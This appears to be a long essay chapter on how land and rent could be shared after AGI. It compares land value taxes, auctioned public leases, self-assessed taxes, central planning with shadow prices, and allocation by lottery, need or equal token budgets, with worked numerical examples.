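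A tax on land's price could also collect much less after AGI than the same rate does now. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. At an interest rate of 30%, with steady rents, a 5% tax takes only a seventh of the rent. Expected growth in rents would raise that share, because buyers would pay more for land relative to its current rent. Doucet describes George's ideal tax as a charge on annual rental value, which would take the same share of the rent at any interest rate.

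### Valuing land without its buildings

This assumes that somebody knows what the bare plot is worth. In a built-up town almost nobody sells bare plots, so an assessor has to take the price of a whole property and subtract the value of the building. If a house sells for 500,000, and reasonable estimates of the building's value run from 200,000 to 260,000, the site is worth between 240,000 and 300,000. ITEP's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Land Value Taxes*, a 2026 brief from a US tax research group, points out that drainage and utility connections count as improvements too. Trammell and Patel make the same point about a farm's irrigation system, which nobody prices separately from the land.

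Assessment errors do more harm as the tax rises. Suppose an assessor puts a plot's rent at 1,200 when it is really 1,000. A tax of half the assessed rent takes 600, which is 100 too much but still leaves the owner 400. A 90% tax takes 1,080, which is more than the plot earns, so the owner is better off abandoning it. A heavy tax on the land's sale price also makes the land harder to assess, because it lowers the share of a property's price that comes from the site. With no tax, the plot adds 20,000 to the property's price, so an error of 2,000 in valuing the building is a tenth of the site's value. Under an annual tax of 20%, the plot adds only 4,000, and the same error is half the site's value.

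AI would probably make ordinary houses much easier to assess, since it could inspect every building and compare every sale. It would help less where one company owns a whole district. ITEP notes that most of a site's value comes from what neighbours and governments do around it. But in such a district, part of that value is a return on the company's own investment in the surrounding sites, and taxing it would discourage the company from improving them. If ownership becomes as concentrated as Trammell and Patel expect, such districts could become common.

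Taxing mineral rent can also discourage exploration. Suppose a search costs 10 and has a one-in-five chance of finding ore worth 100. The expected revenue is 20, so the search is worthwhile. A 60% tax on finds cuts the expected revenue to 8, which is less than the search costs, so nobody searches, even though a lucky finder's 100 looks like pure rent afterwards. The government could fix this by also refunding 60% of the cost of every search, successful or not, so that the searcher spends 4 for an expected 8. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) discuss this kind of tax in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* and warn that treating gains and losses alike is hard in practice.

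Existing land taxes are too low to show how well a high one would work. Most modern versions are *split-rate* taxes, which tax both land and buildings but tax land at a higher rate. ITEP lists only Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Virginia as states that let some municipalities adopt one, and Kentucky and Virginia passed their laws in April 2026. The German state of Baden-Württemberg introduced a land value tax in January 2025, but Doucet calls its effective rate quite low.

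### Public ownership with auctioned leases

Auctions can replace some of the assessor's guesswork. The state keeps the land and offers the use of a plot for a fixed term, such as 50 or 99 years. Developers bid, and the highest bidder pays and builds. The leaseholder can usually sell the remaining years to someone with a better use for the plot. When the term ends, the land returns to the state, which can auction it again.

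If the winner pays everything at the start, the state collects only the rent that bidders foresee. A 99-year lease on a plot that earns 1,000 a year is worth about 19,800 at 5% interest, nearly as much as owning the plot forever. If AGI unexpectedly raises the rent to 10,000 in the tenth year, the leaseholder keeps the extra 9,000 a year for the remaining 90 years. The state can avoid this by charging a yearly rent and revising it, but then it again needs an assessor to estimate what the rent should be.

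Hong Kong and Singapore have leased land on a large scale for decades. Hong Kong's government owns virtually all the land there. In the 2017–18 financial year it raised about HK$165 billion from land premiums, the lump sums developers pay for leases and for changes to their terms. That was more than a quarter of its revenue. By 2023–24, after the property market had fallen, premiums brought in less than HK$20 billion. Many leases also carry a yearly charge of 3% of the property's assessed rental value. That value rises and falls with the market, but it includes the building as well as the land.

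This income has helped Hong Kong keep other taxes low. It has also given the government a reason to want high land prices, and critics have long accused it of releasing too little land. Hong Kong's 2021 census found a median of about 16 square metres of living space per person. Steep hills and protected parkland explain some of the crowding, so the figure doesn't prove the critics right. It does show that public ownership of land hasn't made living space cheap there.

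Singapore's state owned less than half the land in 1960 and owns about 90% now, largely through compulsory purchase. Until 2007, the law allowed it to pay less than market value. The government auctions sites to private developers, but it also builds flats and sells them below market price on 99-year leases. Nearly four in five residents live in these flats, and about nine in ten resident households own their home. Proceeds from land sales go into the national reserves, and the government may spend up to half of the reserves' expected long-term return. That return, which comes from other assets as well as land, pays for nearly a fifth of the annual budget.

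The two cities show that a rich market economy can run on public land, and that the sums involved are large. Neither pays each resident an equal share of the rent. Singapore spreads much of the benefit through cheap flats, so officials set the rules for who may buy them.

Governments also have to be willing to take land back. Singapore did so in 2020, when the leases on 191 terraced houses in the Geylang district ran out and the owners received no compensation. Hong Kong passed a law in 2024 under which most expiring leases renew for another 50 years without a new premium. A lease that always renews for free is similar to private ownership with a small annual tax. Other governments could also find it hard to take land back, for example in Ethiopia, where the constitution puts all urban land in public ownership, as Yimer (2026) describes in *Land Value Capture in Practice*.

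### A tax on the value that owners declare

In their book *Radical Markets* (2018), the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed a method that needs neither assessors nor public ownership. Every owner publicly declares a value for their property and pays a yearly tax on that value. Anyone may buy the property at the declared value, and the owner has to sell. Owners therefore risk losing the property at a low price if they declare too little, and pay too much tax if they declare too much.

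Whether owners tell the truth depends on the tax rate. Imagine an owner who values a plot at 80. Once a year one potential buyer appears, whose own valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Ignoring later years, the declaration that leaves the owner best off is as follows:

| Tax rate | Best value to declare | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 10% |
| 10% | 85 | 15% |
| 20% | 80 | 20% |
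| 30% | 75 | 25% |

With no tax, the owner asks for 90, so buyers who value the plot at between 80 and 90 don't get it. With a 30% tax, the owner declares less than the plot is worth to them, and it sometimes goes to a buyer who values it less than they do. With a 20% tax, the owner declares the plot's true value to them, and the chance of a sale at that price is also 20%. Adding 1 to the declaration would cost a certain 0.20 in extra tax and have a 20% chance of bringing in an extra 1, so the owner gains nothing by exaggerating.

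The method discourages hold-out because the owner of one of the ten plots the company wants, if they asked 60 for a plot worth 10, would owe tax on 60 every year while waiting. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result doesn't apply here, because it requires both sides to be free to refuse and the owner is not.

This is a heavy burden for homeowners. Posner and Weyl suggested a rate of around 7% a year, so the family that wouldn't sell its cottage for less than 2 million would have to declare that value and pay 140,000 a year to be safe from unwanted buyers. If it declared only what it could afford to pay tax on, a company could buy the cottage at that price the same afternoon. AI agents would make this worse by constantly checking every declaration in the country. The tax also falls on buildings, so a family that adds a room worth 100,000 pays another 7,000 a year. Posner and Weyl accepted a rate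 too low to make declarations completely honest, partly to limit this damage to investment.

The method seems much better suited to spectrum, orbits, mining rights and commercial sites, where owners mostly care about money, than to places where people live.

### From Altman's plan to a tax system without wages

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, brought land taxes into the debate about AI in March 2021 with *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021). He predicted that companies and land would become the two dominant sources of wealth, and proposed taxing both to pay for an American Equity Fund. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment of dollars and shares, to spend as they liked.

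Altman offered the numbers as a conversation starter. If the interest rate is 5% and rents stay steady, the land half of the plan would collect a third of the rent, as the table above shows, and landowners would keep the rest.

Later proposals from AI companies have mostly concentrated on what people should receive. Altman has since suggested "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of a powerful AI system's capacity to use, sell or donate. Anthropic lists wealth funds that give citizens stakes in AI revenues among its ideas for a fast transition. At Google DeepMind, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, and a company research paper with the same title assesses twenty-four. The paper mainly recommends a negative income tax rather than a land tax, together with targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, the state pays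 people whose income falls below some level. A land tax could still help to fund the payments, since the recommendation leaves open where the money comes from.

Land taxes have gained support in electoral politics. Hoskins (2026) reports in *Opportunity for Land Value Tax in New Zealand* that Opportunity, a party that wants to pair the tax with a citizen's dividend, won election to New Zealand's parliament in November.

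Korinek and Lockwood give the fullest account of how land would fit into a tax system without wages. In the first of the two stages they describe, machines do the work but people are still the consumers. Wage taxes then raise almost nothing relative to the economy, and a consumption tax becomes the main source of revenue. Taxes on *fixed factors*, such as unimproved land, spectrum, orbital slots and rare-earth deposits, become more valuable than they are now. Governments have made little use of these taxes, partly because it is hard to separate rent from other income, but Korinek and Lockwood argue that the effort is more worthwhile when there are no wages to tax.

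A consumption tax falls partly on land rent, so it overlaps with a land tax. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on rent combined with a one-time levy on initial capital. A 100% consumption tax, which doubles prices, is equivalent to taking half of all rent and half of everyone's initial capital. Under either system, a landlord who receives 1,000 in rent can buy only 500 worth of goods. A government that could tax all consumption as heavily as it liked would not need a separate land tax.

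People evade very high consumption taxes or make things at home instead, which limits how high a government can set them. Where such limits apply, Korinek and Lockwood find that the tax on fixed factors such as land should rise until people who own more land are no better off, on average, than people who own less. They add that if a government can't distinguish land from machines and has to tax both at one rate, that rate should be higher than it would be for machines alone.

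The case for taxing rent directly is even stronger in their second stage, when AI systems control most resources and use them for their own purposes. An AI system that buys no consumer goods pays no consumption tax, but it or its landlord can still owe tax on the site it occupies. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments could tax such rents at close to 100% without changing what the AI systems invest in.

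### Whether there is enough rent to share

Trammell and Patel agree that a land tax avoids the two main drawbacks of taxing capital, since it doesn't slow growth and landlords can't move their land abroad. But they rely mainly on a steep, progressive tax on capital to contain inequality, because natural resources earn only around 5% of world income.

Sharing the rent would still leave the owners of robots vastly richer than everyone else, but a small share of a very large economy can be a lot of money. If AGI makes the economy twenty times as large and land still earns 5% of all income, the rent alone would equal all of today's income. Shared equally, it would give everyone on Earth today's average income, which is much more than most people live on now.

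The amount of rent available to share also tends to match the size of the land problem. If machines are poor substitutes for land, land's share of income rises, and sharing the rent eventually means sharing most of what the economy produces. There is much less rent to share if machines replace land easily, but land then also takes a smaller share of output. The worrying case is in between, where land might earn a small share of total income but still cost more than a person without wages can pay, because other incomes have grown so much.

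### Would AI firms outbid people for living space?

The usual fear about leaving land to markets after AGI is that people without capital would end up with nowhere to live. A data centre or a solar farm might earn far more from a hectare than any family could pay, and the land would go to the highest bidder.

If everyone shares the rent equally, bids that raise the rent of land also raise each person's income. Suppose an island has 100 people and 200 equal plots, each renting for 10 a year. The total rent is 2,000, so each person receives 20 and has 10 left over after renting one plot. If AI firms then bid the rent of every plot up to 1,000, the total rises to 200,000, and each person receives 2,000 and has 1,000 left over after renting one plot.

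In general, if total rent is R and there are N people, someone whose own land costs q a year is left with R/N − q. A person who occupies land of average value per head breaks even however high rents go. The average includes land under factories and data centres as well as homes, so it is more than people need to live on. On the island it is two plots each. Some people may prefer to live on half a plot and spend the rest of the money on other things, and the AI firms will then use more of the island because those people chose to use less.

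This depends on who gets the money. The same 200,000 can have very different effects:

| Who receives the rent | Payment per person | Left after renting one plot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, equally | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Half to the people, half to the state | 1,000 | 0 |
| The state keeps all of it | 0 | −1,000 |
| 100 people and 9,900 AI systems, equally | 20 | −980 |

If the state keeps the revenue, it may spend it on hospitals and parks that people value, but people can't use those services to pay their rent. If AI systems receive shares, each new system shrinks the payment per person. Software is easy to copy, so an equal share for each copy would let anyone who can make copies drain the fund.

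These losses multiply. If the government taxes land at 5% of its price when the interest rate is also 5%, it collects half the rent. If it pays out half of that, and there are as many AI recipients as human ones, a person with no other income can afford only an eighth of the average amount of land. Limiting payments to adult citizens, as Altman proposed, causes a smaller shortfall for families with children and for foreign residents.

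The break-even result also applies only to average land, and rents in some places can rise much faster than the average. Doucet notes that newly rich AI workers are already bidding up land in San Francisco and Seoul. Suppose the average rent per head in a country doubles from 2,000 to 4,000, while a particular tenant's rent rises from 4,000 to 20,000. An equal share of the national rent used to cover half of that tenant's rent, and now it covers a fifth. The tenant can still afford to live somewhere, but can no longer afford their current home. An equal share also wouldn't let anyone outbid the owners of robots for the house on the best beach.

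Without a land tax, people who own their homes outright can ignore the AI firms' bids and stay where they are. A full land value tax ends that protection, because they owe the site's rent even if they stay, and they depend on the yearly payment to cover it. If a later government keeps the tax but stops the payment, owners who can't cover the tax will lose their homes. A household that distrusts its future government could reasonably prefer to own its land untaxed.

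## The view that public planners can allocate resources without market prices

Private owners and governments that auction leases tend to give a site to whoever bids most. Bids depend on how much money people have as well as how much good the site would do. Supporters of public planning want an authority to compare the possible uses directly. If a town needs a clinic more than a casino, they argue, it shouldn't matter that the casino could pay more.

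The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that planners who abolished the market for land and machines would have no way to compare costs, and many people later took the Soviet Union's troubles as proof. Interest in planning has since revived, partly because computers have become more powerful, as Boettke, Candela and Truitt recount in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024). AGI would increase computing power further, but planners also have to know what to calculate, and supporters of planning have given very different answers.

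### Neurath's planning in kind

Otto Neurath (1882–1945), an Austrian economist and philosopher, wanted governments to plan in kind, and took wartime as his model. During the First World War he headed a section on war economics at Austria's Ministry of War. Governments at war worked out how many shells the army needed, and how much steel and transport that would take, without asking whether shells were profitable. The online commentary *Otto Neurath and calculation in kind* quotes his observation that war was fought "with ammunition and the supply of food, not with money". He thought governments could house and feed people in the same way in peacetime.

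Neurath's *Economic Writings* (2004), a posthumous collection, describes the accounts such a government would keep. They record the quantities of mines, fields, forests and swamps, then how much coal, copper and flour these yield, and how much of that goes to households and how much back into production. Anything that leaves one table must appear in another. A Central Economic Administration would use the accounts to draw up complete plans for the country, and the people's representatives would choose one.

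Neurath distrusted profit as a guide to what a country should make. Poor people can't pay for many things they badly need, so nobody profits from making them. And once officials set wages and prices, profits mostly reflect their decisions. If they set miners' wages high and the price of coal low, the mines lose money, no matter how useful the coal is.

Neurath also didn't want to replace money with another unit, such as hours of labour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy* explains that he saw welfare as made up of many things with no common measure, including housing, food, health and leisure. He therefore thought people had to compare whole plans and judge which they preferred. If they couldn't decide that way, he thought it better to toss a coin than to rely on a bad theory.

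One of his examples is a village where a mentally disabled boy looks after the geese and loses ten a year. The child best suited to the job would lose only five. The villagers know that giving the boy a place in their community means losing five more geese a year, and they decide it is worth it without putting a price on either the geese or his place.

In this system, the physical accounts include land along with other resources. A national construction association would make building materials, manage building land and put up the buildings. Peasants could keep farming their own plots in the traditional way as long as the results fitted the plan. According to an article quoted in the online discussion *Article on Neurath*, planners would choose crops based on what people need to eat, much as governments already build schools based on how many children need teaching. The association would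 put a factory, flats or a warehouse on the harbour hectare, depending on which national plan the representatives had chosen, and nobody would bid for the land.

Judging whole plans seems reasonable for a new port or a national park. But a country has millions of plots, and nobody can compare complete national plans for every possible use of each one. The officials who assign ordinary plots need a quicker way to tell what the country gives up when it uses a plot for one thing instead of another.

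### A small plan worked in full

In the late 1930s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a method for allocating limited resources, now called *linear programming*. Each unit of an activity uses fixed amounts of the resources and adds a fixed amount to a total score, and the method finds the mix of activities with the highest score. Kantorovich set out the economic consequences in a book he wrote in 1942, but its publication was delayed for seventeen years, according to Katsenelinboigen's *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*.

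Suppose a planner has 100 plots of land and 110 units of water. A housing block takes 1 plot and 2 units of water, and scores 3. A factory takes 2 plots and 1 unit of water, and scores 4. If x is the number of housing blocks and y the number of factories, the planner has to make

3x + 4y

as large as possible, while keeping x + 2y at or below 100 (the plots) and 2x + y at or below 110 (the water).

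If the planner builds only factories, the land runs out at 50 of them, with 60 units of water unused. If the planner builds only housing, the water runs out at 55 blocks, with 45 plots unused. A mixture of 40 blocks and 30 factories uses up both resources and scores more than either:

| Housing blocks | Factories | Plots used | Water used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0 | 55 | 110 | 165 |
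| 40 | 30 | 100 | 110 | 240 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 |

If the planner gets three more plots but no more water, the best response is to build one block fewer and two factories more, which takes three extra plots and no extra water. Losing the block lowers the score by 3 and the new factories add 8, so the score rises by 5 and each extra plot is worth 5/3. If the planner instead gets three more units of water, the best response is to build two more blocks and one factory fewer. The new blocks add 6 and losing the factory lowers the score by 4, so the score rises by 2 and each extra unit of water is worth 2/3.

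These are the shadow prices of land and water. At these prices, the land and water for a housing block are worth 5/3 + 4/3 = 3, and those for a factory are worth 10/3 + 2/3 = 4. These values equal what the block and the factory score, so no mixture of the two can score more than the total value of the resources, which is 100 × 5/3 + 110 × 2/3 = 240. The plan of 40 blocks and 30 factories scores 240, so no better plan exists.

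The American economist Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel prize with Kantorovich, had worked out the general rule. He explained in his prize lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (Koopmans, 1975), that every activity in an optimal plan exactly covers its costs at the shadow prices, and that no activity left out of the plan would make a profit at those prices.

The rule lets officials quickly judge a new proposal without seeing the rest of the plan. Suppose a proposed data centre takes 1 plot and 4 units of water. At the shadow prices, these are worth 5/3 + 8/3, or about 4.3, so the data centre isn't worth building if it scores only 4. Recalculating the whole plan produces the same figure, because three data centres would displace seven housing blocks and make room for two more factories, a loss of 13, or about 4.3 for each data centre.

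Kantorovich thought this mattered a great deal in practice. In his prize lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (Kantorovich, 1975), he said that no central office could plan a huge economy "up to the last nail". Local managers had to make many of the decisions, so he wanted them to have prices that made a choice profitable for them when it was good for the whole economy. He had first used shadow prices only as an aid to calculation, and saw their economic meaning later. That meaning was awkward in the Soviet Union, where economists disagreed about whether land rent should exist at all when the people owned the land. In the worked plan, land has a rent of 5/3 a plot even though there is no landlord and nobody pays it.

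### Why scarcity prices come back

Scarcity prices arise even without scores. This answers an objection Neurath might have raised, that the shadow prices come from the scores and he never asked anyone to score anything.

Suppose a planner runs two farms. The northern farm could give up one plot and still grow the same crop if it had one more unit of water. The southern farm could give up three units of water and still grow the same crop if it had one more plot. If the planner moves a plot south and three units of water north, both harvests stay the same and two units of water are left over.

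A planner who doesn't want to waste water has to keep swapping land for water between two farms until a plot is worth the same amount of water on both. That rate is the scarcity price of land, measured in water. A very capable AI might find all the useful swaps without calculating the rate, but anyone could work it out from the finished plan.

A planner can therefore abolish landlords, rent payments and the land market, but cannot abolish the scarcity price of land unless there is land to spare or the planner accepts some waste. Accepting waste may be sensible when it is small and the calculations needed to avoid it are difficult. AGI would weaken that justification by making the calculations easier.

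### Who supplies the scores

Suppose the planner raises the score of a housing block from 3 to 9. The plan of 40 blocks and 30 factories now scores 480, but 55 blocks and no factories score 495, so the planner drops the factories and leaves 45 plots empty. The shadow price of land falls to zero, because an extra plot would also stand empty, and the shadow price of water rises to 4.5. Both prices changed only because the planner scored housing higher, since the amounts of land and water and the building methods are the same as before.

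For any housing score between 2 and 8, the best plan is still 40 blocks and 30 factories, so a planner who can't decide whether a block should score 3 or 7 can build the same things either way. The choice between 7 and 9 does matter, because at 9 the best plan has no factories.

The extreme result of having no factories at all comes from assuming that the first factory is worth no more than the thirtieth. A more realistic method would give each additional factory a lower score than the last. The plan would then change more gradually, but someone would have to supply a schedule of scores for each kind of building.

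Kantorovich acknowledged this difficulty. His models described industry better than they described what consumers wanted, which made it hard to choose what to maximise. He suggested that planners might compromise between several goals, or optimise industrial production and leave consumption to experts' judgement. He admitted that "too many 'can' mean that the problem is very far from solution".

Markets also weight people's wishes, in proportion to what each person can spend. Planners object to those weights, often with good reason, but they have to replace them with others. They could use AI to find out how many people want a home near the harbour and how much each would give up for it. But AI couldn't calculate whether a poor family's gain should count for twice as much as a rich family's, or five times, because that depends on what people think is fair.

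### Lange's planning board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange wanted consumers to supply most of the weights. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936), the state owns the means of production and a Central Planning Board sets their prices. The board can start with prices "chosen at random". Consumers, workers, and managers of public firms and resources make their decisions at those prices. The board then raises the prices of things in shortage and lowers the prices of things in surplus, repeating this until no shortages or surpluses remain.

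In the valley with 100 units of water, Lange's board might begin with a price of 3. Users would ask for 120 units, so the board would raise the price. If the price went too high and some water went unused, the board would lower it, and would eventually settle on 5. It wouldn't need to know anything about glasshouses or chip plants. Boettke and colleagues quote the economist Robert Heilbroner's summary that the board only has to watch its warehouses, cutting prices when stocks pile up and raising them when stocks run low.

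Lange's method is harder to apply to land, because every site is different. For a unique site like the harbour hectare, the board would have to count applicants instead of stocks, so the method becomes an auction run by a public official. The board would raise the rent past 30, where the warehouse operator drops out, then past 40, where the developer of the flats drops out, and stop when only the factory's operator was left.

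Mistakes about land also last longer. If the board sets the price of water too low, it finds out within a season and can correct it, but if it sets the rent of waterfront sites too low, warehouses may occupy them for the next fifty years. An AI could test prices in a simulation before anybody builds, but the simulation would have to predict how every user would respond. The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that any central office could have such knowledge.

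Managers may also be unable to decide how much to build from prices alone. In the worked plan, every housing block and factory exactly breaks even at the shadow prices. A manager therefore has no reason to build 40 blocks rather than 20, and if the price of water drops slightly, every manager wants to build as many as possible. This would be less of a problem if unit costs rose as projects got bigger. Otherwise the board would have to tell managers how much to build, as well as what to pay.

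The board would also pay everyone a *social dividend*, as WordDisk's *Lange model* notes. In the 1930s this would have supplemented wages, but after AGI it could be nearly all of most people's income. If everyone received the same amount and nobody had kept an old fortune, consumers would have roughly equal weight, and the board's prices would no longer favour the rich.

Lange changed his mind more than once about whether socialism could work, according to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*. By the 1960s he thought computers could replace the market altogether.

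### Planning by computer

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell worked out a detailed plan of this kind. A planning authority would own the country's industrial equipment and assign it to projects. Each project would have a budget in hours of labour. A leisure centre, for example, might have a yearly budget of 20 person-years, half for staff and half for power, equipment and maintenance. The planners would deduct whatever the centre used from its budget, but they wouldn't pay anybody for it, since the community would own both the centre and the equipment.

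Cockshott and Cottrell replace the market for machines and materials with a computer, but keep prices for consumer goods. Workers would receive a token for each hour they worked and could spend the tokens in shops, which would cancel them. If a product was popular, its price in tokens could rise above the number of hours it took to make, and the planners would know to make more of it.

They defend those prices against socialists who want everything to be free. If everything were free, popular goods would run out, because even considerate people can't tell how much it is reasonable to take without knowing what things cost. Equal rations of each good would solve that problem but would adapt badly to differences in what people want.

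Cockshott and Cottrell also discuss land in unusual detail. They criticise socialist governments for nationalising land without charging rent, since whoever farms the best soil then keeps the benefit, much as a private owner would. Suppose a bushel of corn takes 10 hours of work on the best soil and 20 hours on the worst soil that people need to farm. Under their plan, a farmer on the best soil would pay the community a rent worth 10 hours for each bushel. People could own their houses but would pay rent on the site based on its current value, which is close to a full land value tax.

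Under Cockshott and Cottrell's proposal, a separate body would own all natural resources, license their use and set the rents. The rents would go towards public services, not to the body itself, so it would have no financial reason to approve a mine or a new suburb. Hong Kong's government, by contrast, both allocates land and depends heavily on land sales. Cockshott and Cottrell hope a global body will eventually own natural resources everywhere.

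The main difficulty after AGI would be the unit of account. If almost nothing takes human labour to make, a price in labour hours can't distinguish a factory that wastes water from one that saves it. Cockshott and Cottrell accept that labour hours can undervalue natural resources even today. Pricing in energy wouldn't solve the problem for land, since a house on the best beach may take no more energy to build than the same house in a desert. Shadow prices do better because they reflect every scarce resource at once.

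### State ownership with competing AI entrepreneurs

Cockshott and Cottrell would use prices for consumer goods but not in production. Trammell and Patel describe an economy that uses prices for both, in which the state owns all the capital and AI entrepreneurs compete to use it. The AIs trade with one another and try out new products, while citizens take part in politics but leave production to the AIs.

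Trammell and Patel raise this view when they ask why anyone would keep private ownership after full automation. Large pools of capital can earn higher returns than small ones, so a state that owned everything and shared the proceeds equally might have more to share. They presume that the main reason to keep private property would be to avoid concentrating control over production and the power that comes with it.

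If the state's capital includes land, AI entrepreneurs would bid for the use of the harbour hectare and pay the rent to the state. People would still have to compete with them for space. As on the island where AI firms bid up the rent of every plot, people could afford space only if the state paid out enough of the rent it collected.

The scheme also needs a substitute for bankruptcy. A private entrepreneur who pays 90 to use a site worth only 50 loses 40. An AI entrepreneur would be paying the state with the state's own money, so the same mistake would only move 40 from one public account to another, while the site went to the wrong user. The state would need a rule that gave smaller budgets to AIs whose ventures failed and larger ones to AIs whose ventures did well. The rule would have to specify how long a failing venture could continue and how much risk an AI could take. Whoever wrote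 it would therefore make some of a planner's most important decisions, even if they did not choose the use of any plot.

### Allocation by need

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, would move further from prices. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which wants rich countries to pursue wellbeing within environmental limits instead of economic growth. They object that markets allocate resources by ability to pay, and that advertising strongly influences what people want. Critics have long said that planning a whole economy takes too much computation, but O'Neill and colleagues suggest that with AGI this limit "might no longer apply". Societies could then allocate resources according to "people's genuine needs", through universal public services. AI tools would draw up socially and environmentally sustainable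 options, and citizens would discuss them and choose by direct vote.

This is close to Neurath's choice between whole plans, with AI in place of his statisticians. O'Neill and colleagues offer it as a possibility, not a finished system. They also support taxes that make users pay for environmental damage, so they accept prices for some purposes.

Their proposal would sometimes avoid scarcity prices. They want planners to *satisfice*, which means meeting several minimum requirements at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. If people in the worked plan need 35 housing blocks and 25 factories, these take 85 plots and 95 units of water, leaving 15 plots and 15 units of water. Another plot would then make no difference to meeting those needs, so the shadow price of land is zero, and the spare plots can stay wild.

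But if people need 45 blocks and 30 factories, the planner would need 105 plots and 120 units of water, more than there is. Some needs would go unmet, an extra plot would be valuable again, and the planner would have to decide whose needs came first. Limits on resource use, which O'Neill and colleagues also favour, can have the same effect. If the community decided to build on no more than 80 plots, it couldn't meet even the smaller set of needs.

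AGI could make satisficing easier by finding ways to build homes and factories with less land and water. It could also make satisficing harder if people came to think of more things as needs. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) also wants to judge an economy by how well people live, but keeps prices as one source of information because land, energy and minerals may stay scarce.

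Need is also a poor guide to who should have a particular site. A family may need three bedrooms and a school nearby, but thousands of plots could meet that need. Nobody needs the house on the best beach, but many people would like to live there, and a planner who considers only need has no reason to choose one of those people over another.

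## The view that land should be shared out by lottery, need or equal budgets

Some people would give everyone a fair chance at places such as the house on the best beach, regardless of what they can pay. They start from Henry George's premise that nobody made the land. If land is a common inheritance, everyone alive has an equal claim to it, and making a fortune from robots doesn't strengthen that claim.

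George concluded that the heirs should share the income from land. People who favour lotteries, need or equal budgets want them to share its use as well. Suppose four sisters inherit a lake house, and one of them is very rich. They could auction the use of the house each summer and split the money, but the rich sister would spend every summer at the lake while the other three got cheques. Many families would rather take turns, even if the cheques were large.

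Dividing land by lottery is an old idea. *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (Che, Gale and Kim, 2012) opens with a passage from the Book of Numbers that tells the Israelites to "divide the land by lot for an inheritance among your families". But people already lived in Canaan, as they did in Georgia when the state distributed Creek and Cherokee land by lottery. A lottery is fair only to the people who can enter it, so anyone who proposes one after AGI has to say whether children, foreigners and AI systems are eligible.

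The main objection is that plots will go to people who don't much want them. How often that happens depends on the rule.

### Lotteries, waiting lists, need and rankings

In a simple example, an authority divides three plots among Ann, Ben and Cal, who all like Shore best, then Hill, then Town. Ann values the plots at 90, 10 and 0, while Ben and Cal each value them at 55, 45 and 0. The authority doesn't know these numbers.

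A plain *lottery* gives each of the three people a one-third chance of each plot, which is worth 33.3 on average to each of them. The draw is random, so there is little to gain from flattering or bribing officials. People can still cheat by entering several times or in the names of relatives, and AI agents could submit a million entries in an afternoon, so the authority would need a reliable register of real people.

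A *waiting list* gives plots to whoever applied first. It rewards people who heard about the list early and could live somewhere else in the meantime. People can game it by joining years before they want a plot, and once many do, the length of the list is a poor measure of demand.

Queueing in person is more like a sale in which people give up hours instead of money. If a plot is worth 100 hours of waiting to each of five people, they will keep arriving earlier to get ahead of each other until the winner has waited nearly 100 hours and gained almost nothing. A money payment would have gone to somebody, but nobody receives the hours spent waiting. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, treat queueing as this kind of waste. Authorities sometimes impose inconvenience on purpose. BITRE, an Australian government research bureau, gives the example of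 national parks that close roads to certain campsites so that only dedicated campers reach them. Neither method would work well after AGI if robots could queue or carry camping gear for people.

*Priority by need* gives plots to the applicants with the most points, for example for disability, children or overcrowding. It can direct land to people a lottery would miss, but it also gives applicants a reason to stay in conditions that earn points, such as overcrowding, until their turn comes. Officials can count bedrooms, but they can't check what people privately expect. As Akbarpour and colleagues point out, if an authority offered better terms to anyone who expected a low income, everyone would claim to expect one.

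Checking claims of need helps, but it costs money. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a 2026 survey, the best procedure when checks are costly is to give the plot to a favoured applicant unless somebody else claims a need above a set threshold. The authority then checks the strongest claim and, if it is true, gives that applicant the plot. Other applicants therefore can't win the plot by exaggerating their need, because a claim must both exceed the threshold and pass a check.

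Under *matching by ranked preferences*, people list the plots in order of preference. In the simplest version, officials draw names at random and give each person the remaining plot they ranked highest. Lying can't help, because officials use each list only to choose for the person who wrote it. This improves on a plain lottery when tastes differ. If Cal liked Town best, for instance, he would always get it. But Ann, Ben and Cal submit identical lists, so each still expects 33.3.

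Trying to give more people their first choice can leave those who answer honestly worse off. Harvard changed its rules for assigning students to houses in 1977, filling as many first choices as possible before looking at second choices. Suppose the authority did this with the three plots. If Ben falsely lists Hill first and the others list Shore, Ben is certain of Hill, which is worth 45 to him. Ann and Cal then draw lots for Shore, and the loser gets Town, so Cal's expected value falls to 27.5. If Cal also lists Hill first, he and Ben draw lots for it and expect only 22.5 each, so each wants to be the only one who lies. *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) reports that Harvard's administrators believed many students had listed houses strategically.

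### Equal token budgets

Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed giving people equal budgets of tokens, which buy chances of getting the things on offer. A 40% chance of a plot costs 40% of its token price. People report how much they value each plot, and a computer spends their tokens in the way that suits them best. It adjusts the prices until the chances people buy for each plot add up to 100%.

With one token each, Ann, Ben and Cal end up with these chances:

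| | Shore | Hill | Town | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token price | 1.65 | 1.35 | 0 | |
| Ann | 61% | 0% | 39% | 54.5 |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 30% | 33.3 |
| Cal | 20% | 50% | 30% | 33.3 |

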